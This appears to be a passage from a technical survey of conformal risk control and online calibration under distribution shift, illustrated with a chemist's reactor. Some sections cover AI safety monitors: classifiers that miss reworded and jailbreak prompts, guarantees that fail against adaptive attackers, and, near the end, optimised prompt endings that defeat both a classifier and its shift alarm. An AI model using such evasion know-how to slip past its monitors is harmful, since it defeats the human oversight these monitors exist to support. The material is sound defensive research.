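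Part of the allowance comes from counting every query as a failure, although passing a request to a person is usually a safe action for a safety monitor. Counting only incorrect sets lowers the bound on the expected failure rate in this example from 28% to 23%. Skalse and colleagues also prove a high-probability bound, but at 90% confidence it guarantees only about 31% coverage here.

An experiment tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. A small language model, DistilBERT, was trained on ordinary prompts, then classified 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 rewritten to evade safeguards. In a separate test, DistilBERT's accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts and 59% on rewritten ones. The method requested labels in about 5% of rounds, and its coverage stayed above the guaranteed level.

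On the rewritten prompts with a 75% target, increasing the number of caution levels from 8 to 64 cut the average set size from 5.75 labels to 2.99. Coverage fell from 77.6% to 72.1%, which is below the target but far above the 48% that the theorem guarantees. Adaptive conformal inference produced only somewhat smaller sets at the same coverage, even though it saw every label and the caution-level method used about a twentieth of them.

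The guarantee assumes that the sequence of prompts is fixed in advance. It covers an attacker who knows the model and the algorithm, but not one who changes the next prompt in response to the monitor's earlier decisions, as a persistent attacker would. The method also requires that a single label show how every caution level would have performed. The chemist's measurements do not meet this requirement, because a reading at 160 °C does not show what would have happened at 170 °C.

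## When the decision rule changes the data it is judged on

The chemist can judge a new policy from past runs if her old policy sometimes used the same settings, but she has to correct for how often each policy uses them. Suppose her reactor can run at three temperatures. She picked the temperature for each of 200 runs at random, using the old policy's probabilities, and an optimiser now proposes a new policy that favours the hottest setting because of its yield.

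| Temperature (°C) | Old policy | New policy | New ÷ old | Past runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 160 | 3 |
| 165 | 15% | 30% | 2 | 30 | 3 |
| 180 | 5% | 60% | 12 | 10 | 4 |

Her violation rate was 10/200, or 5%, well within the target of 10%. But most of the 200 runs were at 150 °C, which the new policy would seldom use. At 180 °C, which it would use most of the time, four runs in ten exceeded the pressure limit.

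### Likelihood-ratio weights

The repair is to count each past loss in proportion to how much more often the new policy would take the same action. If π₀ is the old policy and π₁ the new one, then

E[loss under π₁] = E[(π₁(a)/π₀(a)) × loss under π₀].

The identity holds because the old policy takes action a with probability π₀(a), which cancels the denominator. For the chemist, a violation at 150 °C counts as 0.125 of a violation and one at 180 °C counts as 12. The estimated violation rate under the new policy is (3 × 0.125 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 12)/200, or 27%.

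Reweighting requires that the reactor respond to each setting as it did before and that the old policy sometimes take every action the new one might take. If a plant has only run at 150 °C, no weighting of its data gives information about 180 °C. Large ratios also make the estimate noisy. Four runs supply 88% of the estimate here, and one fewer violation at 180 °C would have lowered it by 6 percentage points.

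Fannjiang and colleagues used such ratios to correct prediction sets for an algorithm that was already fixed. The chemist wants to use them to choose a policy, so she again faces the bias towards candidates whose risk she has underestimated. Suppose an optimiser offers her 20 policies, each with a true risk of 12%, and her estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each estimate is right on average, but each policy still has a 25% chance of appearing to meet the 10% target. The chance that at least one appears to meet it is 99.7%, so if she deploys whichever policy passes, she will almost always deploy an unsafe one.

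Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Prinster and colleagues point out that it gets worse over several rounds, because each choice moves the data further from the region where the estimates are reliable.

### A bound that needs no ratios

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, proved a bound for any kind of shift, including shifts that the agent did not cause. The user gives each calibration case a weight w_i between 0 and 1, then chooses the smallest caution level λ for which

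(Σ w_i L_i(λ) + B)/(Σ w_i + 1) ≤ α.

With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary rule for conformal risk control. If the loss lies between A and B and never rises with λ, then

E[loss] ≤ α + (B − A) Σ w̃_i d_i,

where w̃_i is w_i divided by Σ w_i + 1. The distance d_i measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes when calibration case i and the new case swap places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For exchangeable data every d_i is zero, so the bound returns to α and the weights do no harm. For independent cases, d_i is at most twice the distance between the distribution of case i and that of the new case.

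The distance between the chemist's two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, which is 0.70. Twice that is more than 1, so the bound for an approval threshold calibrated on her old runs is useless if she switches fully to the new policy. If she instead follows the new policy in a random 5% of runs, the distance falls to 0.035 and the bound is 17%. This is still loose, because with true violation rates of 2%, 10% and 40% at the three temperatures, the mixed policy would have a violation rate of only 6.2% even with no threshold.

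The bound is loose because it ignores the direction of the change, so it rises just as much when a policy moves towards safer actions. She can't improve it by weighting some runs more than others, since all 200 came from the same policy and are equally far from the new one. Lowering every weight shrinks the gap, but it also gives the imaginary worst case a larger share of the average, and removing the gap entirely would mean setting every weight to zero and discarding the data.

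Such weights are more useful when some cases resemble the new one more than others do. Farinhas and colleagues recommend weights that fall exponentially with distance, so under steady drift, recent cases get more weight. The theorem requires the user to fix the weights in advance. If the weights depend on the data, an average of distances conditional on the weights replaces the d_i.

### Capping the ratio

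The chemist knows both policies exactly, so she can do better than a bound based on distance alone. In Conformal Policy Control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, she limits how far the new policy may depart from the old one and uses the old data to set the limit. For a ratio cap ρ, the deployed policy is

π_ρ(a) ∝ min(π₁(a), ρπ₀(a)).

The rule returns the old policy when ρ is at most 0.125, the smallest ratio in the table, and the new policy when ρ is 12 or more. The cap applies before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so the final ratio can exceed ρ. At ρ = 2, for instance, the deployed policy uses 180 °C four times as often as the old one does.

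She calibrates ρ in four steps.

1. Start with a small ρ and give each past run the weight min(π₁(a)/π₀(a), ρ).
2. Add an imaginary next run with the worst loss B and the largest weight that any action could have.
3. Divide the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights, including the imaginary run in both.
4. If the result is at most α, raise ρ and repeat. At the first failure, stop and use the last value that passed.

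In this example, the largest possible weight equals the cap ρ whenever ρ is between 0.125 and 12. At ρ = 0.4, the weighted losses sum to 3 × 0.125 + 7 × 0.4, and the imaginary run adds 0.4, for a total of 3.575. The weights sum to 160 × 0.125 + 40 × 0.4 + 0.4, or 36.4. Dividing the first total by the second gives 9.8%, which passes. The last column of the next table uses the true violation rates above, which the chemist would not know.

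| ρ | Use of 150, 165 and 180 °C | Calibration result | True violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80%, 15%, 5% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| 0.2 | 71%, 21%, 7% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.3 | 63%, 28%, 9% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| 0.4 | 56%, 33%, 11% | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 50%, 38%, 13% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 20%, 60%, 20% | 16.1% | 14.4% |
| 12 | 10%, 30%, 60% | 31.3% | 27.2% |

If she tries caps in steps of 0.1, she stops at 0.5 and deploys the policy for 0.4. She then uses each of the two hotter settings about 2.2 times as often as before. The search stops at the first failure because continuing until a higher cap happened to pass would bring back the optimiser's curse.

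She can draw an action without calculating the rescaled probabilities by proposing one from the old policy and accepting it with probability min(π₁(a)/(ρπ₀(a)), 1). At ρ = 0.4 she accepts every proposal of 165 or 180 °C but only 31% of proposals of 150 °C, and she needs 2.2 proposals per run on average. This procedure, called rejection sampling, matters most for language models and protein design, where there are too many possible outputs to add up their probabilities. When ρ is large, proposing from the new policy is more efficient.

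The cap limits the damage a poor optimiser can do, but a better optimiser still leads to a better deployed policy. The new policy above favours the most dangerous setting, so the chemist reaches her limit early. If the optimiser had proposed the three temperatures 10%, 89% and 1% of the time, the same 200 runs would have allowed a cap of 1.1. She could then have used 165 °C for 60% of runs instead of 33%.

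### The guarantee and its stability term

Suppose the expected loss of the old policy is at most α and every loss lies between 0 and B. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss at the next round satisfies

E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

The stability term ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. The proof resembles the one for conformal risk control. An imaginary colleague who also sees the next run chooses a cap at least as large as the chemist's, and the weighted average loss is at most α for every fixed cap up to the colleague's. Given the bag of runs, each run's weight is now the probability that it is the next run. But the chemist's cap depends on which run is missing from her calibration data, and ε accounts for this.

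In her example, removing one of the seven violations at the hotter settings would raise the exact stopping point by 30%, from 0.42 to 0.54. Removing a safe run would barely change it. If one replacement in ten made a 30% difference and the others made none, ε would be 0.03, and a target of 10% would become a guarantee of 12.7%.

Unlike the generalised form of conformal risk control, this theorem does not require a smooth loss, because ρ changes the policy but not the loss of each action. The cap makes the policy smooth, since raising ρ by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%. The loss can therefore be a yes or no, such as whether a protein can be made.

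The guarantee is only marginal, and it still rests on several assumptions. Every policy must be able to take the same actions, which the user can arrange by mixing a little of the old policy into each new one. The contexts must keep coming from the same distribution. The old policy must also pass the calibration test on the data at hand. If the old policy fails, the method still falls back on it, but the theorem does not cover that case.

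### Exact weights and practical weights

The weights in the chemist's example are exact because all her data came from one policy. Once she deploys the capped policy, trains another and repeats this, each new policy depends on the results of earlier runs. The exact weight of a run is then the total probability of the orderings of the data in which that run comes last, divided by the total probability of all orderings.

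With one past run there are two orderings. Suppose the old policy chose 150 °C and the new policy would next choose 180 °C. That order has probability 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The reverse order has probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. The past run therefore has a weight of 0.005/0.485, or about 1%, and the unseen run has the other 99%. With 20 past runs there are more than 10¹⁹ orderings. For each, the chemist would also need to know which policies her optimiser would have trained if the results had arrived in that order.

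Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past data as draws from one mixture of the past policies. The weight of a run is then the probability of its action under the capped policy divided by that action's probability under the mixture. They estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of actions, so the worst-case term may be too small if the sample misses an action with a larger ratio. The calculation is fast, but the theorem covers only the exact weights, so the evidence for the practical method is experimental from the second round onwards.

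### Experiments in which limits on risk helped

The first experiment used active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the data it learns from. A Gaussian process predicted the motion of a robot arm, the noise of an aerofoil or a patient's use of health care. The acquisition policy favoured records whose outcomes the model was most uncertain about. Prinster and colleagues added an artificial constraint that made records infeasible if they departed from the main pattern in the data, and the policy often favoured these records.

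Conformal Policy Control kept the violation rate at its 20% target on all three data sets while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than with no limit on violations, apparently because fewer infeasible choices left more of the budget for useful data. The constraint was designed to oppose the acquisition policy, so the size of the benefit may differ under natural constraints.

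The second experiment used an Ehrlich function, an artificial test problem that imitates biological molecule design. The task was to improve sequences of 32 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32, by assembling four patterns of four tokens each. Many sequences are infeasible, as many proteins are. A genetic algorithm that started from a single feasible sequence generated the initial data. Prinster and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs in which the second sequence improved on the first, and used it as the safe policy. In each later round, they trained the model to prefer better sequences, then capped it before sampling.

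Without the cap, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%. The cap limited that share, and runs with targets above 60% slightly outperformed the uncapped model. Limits this permissive suit a laboratory where an infeasible sequence wastes a test, but not a chemical process where a violation could damage a reactor. The result does not imply that strict limits also improve a search.

The third experiment was a constrained Bayesian optimisation problem with two inputs. The safe policy was a normal distribution that lay mostly inside the feasible region but away from the best point. A Gaussian process modelled the objective, and a classifier modelled the unknown constraint. The standard method chose inputs at random in proportion to their expected benefit, and a temperature setting controlled how strongly it favoured the best ones.

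| | Standard method | With Conformal Policy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, target 40% | above 40% at all three temperatures | well below 40% at all three |
| Reward | similar or lower | similar or higher |

Lowering the temperature slightly reduced the standard method's violations in early rounds, but no formula links a temperature to a violation rate. A user would have to find an acceptable setting by trial and error, causing violations along the way. Setting the cap requires only the target and data from the safe policy.

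SAFE-BOCP, which addresses the same type of problem, needs only one safe setting to begin but allows a very risky trial after a long safe run. Conformal Policy Control prevents this by limiting the expected loss at each round, but the chemist needs past data from a policy that chose actions at random, with known probabilities, and sometimes tried the settings she now wants to use more often.

### High-probability control for a policy that keeps learning

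Even with exact weights, an expected loss of 10% is an average over calibration sets, so some sets can produce a policy with a much higher risk. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the deployed policy's risk at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. They also replace the mixture approximation, because no theory relates its weights to the exact ones.

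The weights come from a table with one row for each policy and one column for each run, including a provisional next run. Each entry is the probability that the row's policy gives to the action in the column's run. The Sinkhorn algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1, and the last row then contains the weights. The rescaling keeps the requirement that each run occupy exactly one place in the order, without listing every possible order.

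For the record with one past run, the Sinkhorn weight on that run is 9%, and the exact weight is 1%. The difference shrinks as data accumulate. If the chemist evaluated the uncapped new policy on her 200 runs, each run at 180 °C would have a weight of 5.6% instead of 5.7%. However, the method holds the sequence of learned policies fixed when it reorders the data, so it still leaves out the policies that other orders would have produced.

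The second addition is a safety margin that allows for the choice between candidates.

1. Estimate the risk of every candidate policy with the Sinkhorn weights, giving the provisional run the worst possible loss.
2. For each run and candidate, multiply the weight by the difference between the run's loss and the candidate's estimated risk.
3. Multiply these numbers by random draws from a standard normal distribution, one draw per run, and add them up for each candidate. Record the largest total.
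4. Repeat many times. The margin is the level that the recorded totals stay below in a share 1 − δ of the repetitions.
5. Keep the candidates whose estimated risk plus the margin is at most α. If none remain, use the safe policy.

Because the margin covers the largest underestimate among all the candidates, the user may pick any candidate that remains, even if the risk is not monotone in the setting that varies between them. But every candidate receives the same margin, so one candidate with a noisy risk estimate can disqualify the rest. If the chemist includes the uncapped new policy and sets δ to 0.1, the noise in that policy's estimate alone makes the margin at least 12.7 percentage points, so no candidate could meet a 10% target. If she considers only caps up to 0.4, the margin is about 4 points, which allows only a policy slightly bolder than the old one.

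The guarantee is asymptotic. As the number of rounds grows, the probability that the deployed policy's risk exceeds α falls to δ or less. The proof assumes a fixed, finite number of candidates and a minimum probability for every action under every policy. It also requires the deployed policies to converge, in the sense that their average squared distance from some reference policy tends to zero. The theorem is therefore least informative about the early rounds, when data are scarce and the policy is changing fastest. It also applies to each round separately. Over 50 rounds with δ = 0.1, the expected number of rounds with an unsafe policy could be 5, and the risk in those rounds could be as high as B.

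Guo and colleagues tested their method on three tasks with changing policies. They compared it with Rolling Risk Control, Conformal Policy Control, and an online version of conformal risk control that uses ordinary likelihood ratios.

| Task | Risk to control | α | δ | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | share of malignant tumours missed | 4% | 0.1 | 500 |
| Choosing one of six shares | probability of choosing the worst | 10% | 0.1 | 500 |
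| Safety questions for a language model | error rate among answered questions | 10% | 0.2 | 200 |

The high-probability version had the lowest risk on all three tasks and met its reliability target. On the cancer data, where risk falls steadily as the policy diagnoses more tumours as malignant, a version without the margin kept the average risk below 4% from the start, with an initial 50 cases split between training and calibration, while the methods it was compared with needed more data. Its risk estimates had less bias and variance than those based on ordinary likelihood ratios. This comparison is the clearest evidence for the new weights, because the two methods differed only in how they weighted past cases.

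A policy that refuses every question makes no errors, so low risk alone is weaker evidence for the margin than a comparison with other methods. In a comparison on the medical answers described earlier, with no shift, the new method met its reliability target and was much less conservative than Learn Then Test. Generalised conformal risk control was less conservative but not reliable enough. The language-model task did not test feedback shift either. Guo and colleagues saved 11 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during one training run and replayed them in order, so the answers collected for calibration never affected the next version.

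## What the guarantees promise under distribution shift

The table compares what happens to the guarantee for a calibrated caution level when conditions change, under batch methods such as conformal risk control, weighted methods such as Conformal Policy Control, and online methods such as adaptive conformal inference and SAFE-BOCP.

| | No shift | Shift caused by a known policy | Unknown shift in the world | Fallback becomes unsafe |
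|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | expected loss at the next round is at most α | no useful bound for a large change | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Weighted | same as batch, plus a stability term | expected loss is at most α plus a stability term, if the weights are exact | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Online | average loss stays near or below α | average holds | average holds | no guarantee, and the method may stay at the unsafe fallback |

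### No shift, or a shift the user causes

Without a shift, batch and weighted methods limit the risk of the next round, while online methods limit only the average risk across rounds. Suppose the chemist recalibrates after every run by ranking each new run among all the earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, her misses are independent, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain. At a 10% miss rate, she should expect about 100 misses in 1,000 runs, give or take 10, and they will cluster only by chance.

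Her true miss probability also approaches the target. For independent data without ties, a bound by Gui and colleagues puts it within 6 percentage points of the target on average after 100 rounds, and within 1.7 points after 1,000. Under adaptive conformal inference with a constant step, the miss probability never converges in this way.

If the chemist causes the shift by adopting a new policy, weighted methods can still bound the risk of the next round. Prinster and colleagues' bound assumes a stationary environment, where only the policy changes, so it fails if the catalyst ages at the same time. An online method needs no weights because it observes the new policy's losses. But it learns from them only after they occur, while a weighted method can reject a dangerous policy before anyone uses it.

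### An unknown shift

When the data distribution shifts, a batch method keeps its old threshold and gives no warning. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) measured the resulting loss of coverage for four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. The calibration data were 300 harmless prompts, the shifted data were 200 harmful prompts reworded by GPT-4o, and the target coverage was 90%.

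| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting failed for three of the four classifiers. Leong estimated the weights by training a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones, using each classifier's internal representation of the text. These representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the model could separate the two groups perfectly. As a result, every old prompt received the same minimum weight, which left the shift uncorrected. This failure is easy to overlook because the weights would also be equal if there had been no shift.

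In another test, the shifted data were jailbreak prompts from public collections. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Both tests were harsh because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, and weights based on the text alone are not designed to correct for a change in the labels.

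An online method's guarantee on average error holds under any distribution shift, as long as the method observes every outcome. The proof for SAFE-BOCP does not assume that the reactor stays the same, so the violation budget holds even if the catalyst fails halfway through the campaign.

### An unsafe fallback

All three groups rely on a safe fallback. In the chemist's use of conformal risk control, a rejected run counts as zero loss only because she does something safe instead. If that alternative becomes dangerous, rejecting more runs may increase her losses. Conformal Policy Control falls back on the old policy, whose past data will still make it look safe after conditions have changed.

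SAFE-BOCP can get stuck at an unsafe seed, a case that Zhang and colleagues rule out by assumption. Suppose the chemist plans 1,000 trials with a target violation rate of 10%, and the first 500 are safe. Her only seed setting then becomes unsafe, as do the other settings the algorithm tends to choose. After at most 56 violations, the algorithm returns to the seed and stays there. All of the last 500 trials are violations, so her overall rate is 50%, even if a safe setting exists elsewhere.

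A fallback that fails occasionally does less harm. If it fails in 5% of trials, below the internal target of about 9.9%, the counter still falls on average while the algorithm uses the fallback. The long-run violation rate stays near the target, but this is no longer certain. If the fallback fails in 20% of trials, the counter rises on average, and the algorithm eventually uses only the fallback, with a violation rate of about 20%.

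### Bursts of violations

Even with a safe fallback, a method can meet its average guarantee while its violations cluster in a short period. In the same SAFE-BOCP campaign, T = 1,000, α = 0.1, η = 2 and the counter starts at 0. Each safe trial lowers the counter by 0.197, and each violation raises it by 1.803. After 500 safe trials, the counter is at −98.6.

If conditions then change, the counter rises above 0 only after 55 violations in a row, and until then β stays at 0, the least cautious value. After the 55th violation, the chemist's violation rate is 55/555, or 9.9%, which is still within her target. A 56th violation is possible before the algorithm has to return to the seed set.

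A burst of violations can be longer if it comes later. If the first 900 trials are safe, the next 99 can all be violations, and the overall violation rate is still 9.9%. In practice, the Gaussian process would learn from the first failures and probably avoid some of the later ones, but the proof does not depend on this.

The chemist can limit such bursts by setting a floor below which the counter cannot fall. After any sequence of outcomes, the counter with a floor is at least as high as the original, so she still returns to the seed set whenever the original would have required it, and the proof still holds. A floor of −10 would allow at most 7 violations in a row. The drawback is that she would have less freedom to explore after a long safe period.

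Adaptive conformal inference already keeps λ from falling below −η. Over any m consecutive rounds, its miss rate exceeds α by at most (1 + 2η)/(mη). With η = 0.005, this bound is 202/m, which still allows misses in half of a 500-round window. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) derives window bounds for longer-range forecasts in a similar way and warns that they may be uninformative for windows of fixed length.

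### Guarantees over windows

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) presents a method for controlling errors over shorter periods. The method was partly a response to the criticism that adaptive conformal inference might reach its target only because periods of too much caution cancel periods of too little.

Their method runs eight copies of adaptive conformal inference with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. It averages their caution levels, giving more weight to copies with lower recent quantile loss. Each round it also spreads a little of the total weight equally across all the copies, so one that did badly in the past can regain influence quickly when conditions change.

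For any window of a chosen length m, Gibbs and Candès bound the average squared distance between the level used and the ideal level. One term of the bound shrinks roughly as √(log m/m), and another grows with how much the ideal level moves in total during the window. Unlike their earlier result for single rounds, this bound does not require a hidden Markov model or fixed scores.

The constants are too large to support a safety case. With these step sizes and a 500-round window, the formula allows a typical gap of about 70 percentage points between the miss probability and its target, even if nothing shifts and past scores describe the present perfectly. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. In one simulation, the jumps in the data became 20 times larger and later returned to their original size. The method adjusted its step size both times, while an earlier way of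 combining step sizes adjusted slowly to the first change and never to the second.

The new method also loses the exact long-run guarantee unless two of its settings shrink towards zero, which would make it slower to adapt. Gibbs and Candès recommend keeping the settings constant or changing them slowly, and found the resulting long-run bias too small to matter in their examples.

### The price of never exceeding the budget

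Some users need the violation count to stay within budget after every round. In *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints*, Liu describes a factory that predicts the possible faults in each part before inspecting it. If the prediction omits the true fault, staff must correct the error immediately. The correction budget starts at zero and gains one unit before every tenth part. An omission on the fourth part would exceed the budget, even if the final omission rate would be below 10%.

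Liu therefore allows at most ⌊αt⌋ misses in the first t rounds, for every t. This limit requires larger prediction sets than the best sets that miss with probability α in each round, and Liu measures the total extra size over all rounds. To isolate the effect of the limit, Liu assumes independent data and a forecaster who knows their distribution perfectly.

Even a forecaster who knows the exact outcome probabilities cannot predict individual outcomes. If each of her sets has exactly a 10% chance of missing, the probability that she stays within the limit on misses throughout T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. To be certain of staying within it, she has to use larger sets when she has few misses left and smaller sets when she has many.

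Together, these adjustments increase the average set size. In one of Liu's examples, lowering the miss probability from 10% to 5% increases the average set size by 0.0606, while raising it from 10% to 15% reduces it by only 0.0594. The more she varies the miss probability, the larger the net increase.

How fast the price grows depends on when someone measures it. The last column ignores constant factors.

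| Measure | Growth | For a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected price at a final round known in advance | log T | 14 |
| Highest expected price at any round up to T | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| Average over runs of each run's highest price | √T | 1,000 |

When only the total at the final round matters, the forecaster can plan to use all her allowed misses by then. At each round, she counts the ways to finish with exactly the allowed number of misses, and sets her miss probability to the share of those ways in which this round is a miss. The resulting variations in her miss probability add only about log T to the penalty.

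If someone may check the excess set size at any round, the forecaster must not let it build up early and recover it later. The forecaster still needs a reserve of unused misses to absorb bad luck. A reserve of L misses adds an amount proportional to L to the excess, because every unused miss means that the sets were larger than necessary. A smaller reserve forces the forecaster to vary the miss probability more, which adds about T/L² over T rounds. The two amounts balance when L is about T^(1/3).

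The √T rate comes from measuring each run at its worst round. After bad luck, the forecaster has to make up for the extra misses with larger sets, and over T rounds the typical excess is about √T. Good luck lets her use smaller sets, so the effect largely cancels in an average over runs at a fixed round, but not if we pick each run's worst round in hindsight.

In a simulation of 16,380 rounds, Liu's rule for an unknown horizon added at most 18.9 to the total set size in expectation. This is only about 0.13% of the total, although the best possible rule would have added about 5.7. The increase is this small partly because the data did not drift and a set containing every outcome was only slightly larger than an ordinary one. Under drift, a forecaster who learns each outcome immediately can still stay within the limit, but the rates in the table no longer bound the extra set size.

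A hard limit still allows bursts of misses. After 500 rounds without a miss, it permits 55 in a row, as SAFE-BOCP does. Liu's rule for an unknown horizon keeps the reserve of unused misses below 12 at that point, but it may have to output an empty set, which is a deliberate miss. The chemist would be safer if unused violations expired, as they do when she sets a minimum value for the counter.

### Empty compliance

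A method can also meet its long-run coverage target without using the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a rule that outputs the largest possible set in a fraction 1 − α of rounds and the smallest in the rest. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar rule, the Trivial Predictor, as a baseline. With α = 0.1, the Trivial Predictor outputs nine infinite sets and one empty set in each cycle of ten rounds. These sets give the user no information about the outcome, but coverage returns to exactly 90% at the end of each cycle.

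*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) criticises the long-run rate for allowing such rules. Researchers use this rate because they have few alternatives when the sequence is arbitrary. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains that a guarantee for each separate round is impossible in that setting unless the prediction set contains every outcome.

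The trick shows up in the regret, which keeps growing, as it did when the chemist used a width of 5 bar for nine rounds and zero for the tenth. Another test is to calculate the miss rate separately for each caution level. The Trivial Predictor fails this test because its miss rate is 0% with infinite sets and 100% with empty ones. Gibbs and Candès describe multivalid conformal prediction, which is designed to have a miss rate of α at every level it uses, but it adapted poorly to shifts in their simulations.

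Users can ask for the size of the prediction sets as well as their coverage. For a decision procedure, the equivalent of set size is the share of rounds in which it uses the fallback.

### Risky actions

An average failure rate can also meet its target when one of the actions is dangerous. Suppose a hospital gives 95% of its patients a drug that fails 1% of the time and sends the other 5% for surgery that fails 80% of the time. The overall failure rate is 4.95%, which meets a 5% target.

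*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* applies the target to each action separately. At least 95% of the patients who receive surgery must have an outcome at least as good as a level promised in advance, and the same holds for those who receive the drug. This is difficult because the prediction sets determine which patients receive each action, so changing the sets also changes the groups that need calibrating.

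The method gives each action its own threshold. For each possible diagnosis of a new patient, it adds the patient to the calibration data with that diagnosis, refits all the thresholds together, and keeps the diagnosis if the resulting set contains it. It then chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome over the diagnoses it kept.

In a test on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions, the new method was the only one to meet a 5% miss rate for every action it used. It also made fewer critical errors than its competitors. The competitors never chose quarantine, while the new method chose it for 2.72% of cases. But its prediction sets contained an average of 3.37 of the four diagnoses, so they ruled out very little. Sets from the method with only an overall guarantee were almost as large, averaging 3.25 diagnoses.

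The guarantee assumes exchangeable data and a finite list of actions. It therefore improves on the original guarantee when there is no shift, but an unknown shift can break it as easily as the original.

### Severe errors

Any method with a loss of 0 or 1, like SAFE-BOCP's counter, treats a fatal error the same as a trivial one. The obvious remedy is to weight errors by severity. For example, the chemist could assign a loss of 1 to a minor leak and 1,000 to an explosion. A limit of 0.1 on the expected loss would permit, on average, at most one leak in 10 runs or one explosion in 10,000.

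The larger maximum loss requires far more data. The imaginary worst case in conformal risk control now has a loss of 1,000, so the chemist needs at least 9,999 calibration runs. With exactly 9,999, she can use only a caution level at which every run had zero loss. SAFE-BOCP with the same losses, η = 2 and a counter starting at 0 would require a campaign of at least 10,005 trials.

The stability term in Conformal Policy Control also grows with the maximum loss. In the earlier example with ε = 0.03, this term would be about 30, or 300 times the target.

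A separate limit on explosions would not avoid the problem, because conformal risk control still needs 9,999 runs to certify a rate of one in 10,000. For severe errors this rare, the chemist has to rely on other evidence, such as the strength of the reactor vessel.

### Alarms that detect a shift

Batch and weighted methods offer no protection against an unknown shift, but users can monitor the data for a shift and stop relying on these methods when an alarm is raised. A conformal martingale does this monitoring by tracking the winnings from bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, and it raises an alarm when the winnings grow large.

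1. Start with a wealth of 1 and a fixed set of reference scores from before deployment.
2. For each new score, find the share p of reference scores at or below it. Without a shift, p should average about ½.
3. Before seeing the score, choose a bet b, which is positive if p seems likely to be high and negative if it seems likely to be low. Afterwards, multiply the wealth by 1 + b(p − ½) − |b|ε.
4. Raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

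The term |b|ε lowers each bet's payoff to allow for errors in the reference set. With 1,000 reference scores, ε is 0.043 at 95% confidence. If the reference set is accurate to within ε, the bets cannot make money on average unless the distribution shifts. Without a shift, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however long the monitor runs. Including the 5% chance that the reference set is less accurate than this raises the limit on the probability of a false alarm to 9.75%.

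Earlier versions of the monitor compared each score with all the scores so far, so after a shift the new scores gradually became part of the reference and looked normal. A fixed reference set avoids this, but late shifts are still hard to catch because the monitor loses wealth on every bet it makes before the shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) divides the initial wealth among many bettors, each starting at a different round, so the one that starts just after the shift still has its full share.

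With this method, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift. Suppose the logarithm of the active bettor's wealth rises by 0.05 per round after the shift. Its wealth then takes 60 rounds to grow from 1 to 20. If the shift comes after 4,000 quiet rounds, detection takes about 166 additional rounds, plus a smaller term. At a new violation rate of 30%, the chemist would have about 68 violations before the alarm.

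Liu and colleagues prove that no method with a permanent limit on false alarms can avoid this logarithmic growth, even one that is given both distributions. In tests on artificial data and corrupted images, their method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier martingales when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal scores.

A change in the scores may be harmless, so the user also has to decide which alarms matter. *WATCH* (2025) combines a martingale with weights to adapt to mild changes in the inputs and raise an alarm for harmful ones. It also diagnoses whether the link between inputs and outcomes has changed or the inputs differ too much from past data to correct for.

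Leong tested a simpler alarm on the four safety classifiers. It compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream. Each of 800 simulated streams contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections, most of them harmful. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm went off an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift. It missed no shifts, but in 68 streams it went off before the shift began.

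Detection was less reliable when the changes were smaller or more varied. In a simulation, reworded harmful prompts had to make up at least 20% of the traffic before the alarm caught them 80% of the time. A method that accumulates small deviations could detect a 4% share, but only after about 930 prompts, about 37 of them harmful. When harmless traffic came from several sources, including computer code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

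Attackers can defeat the classifier and its alarm together. Leong used 22 harmful prompts with endings optimised to make DeBERTa rate them as safe. Their scores resembled those of harmless prompts, and DeBERTa's alarm failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard usually rated the same prompts as harmful, but its alarm went off in only 14 of 40 runs. With so few prompts, these figures only roughly indicate how often such attacks would succeed.

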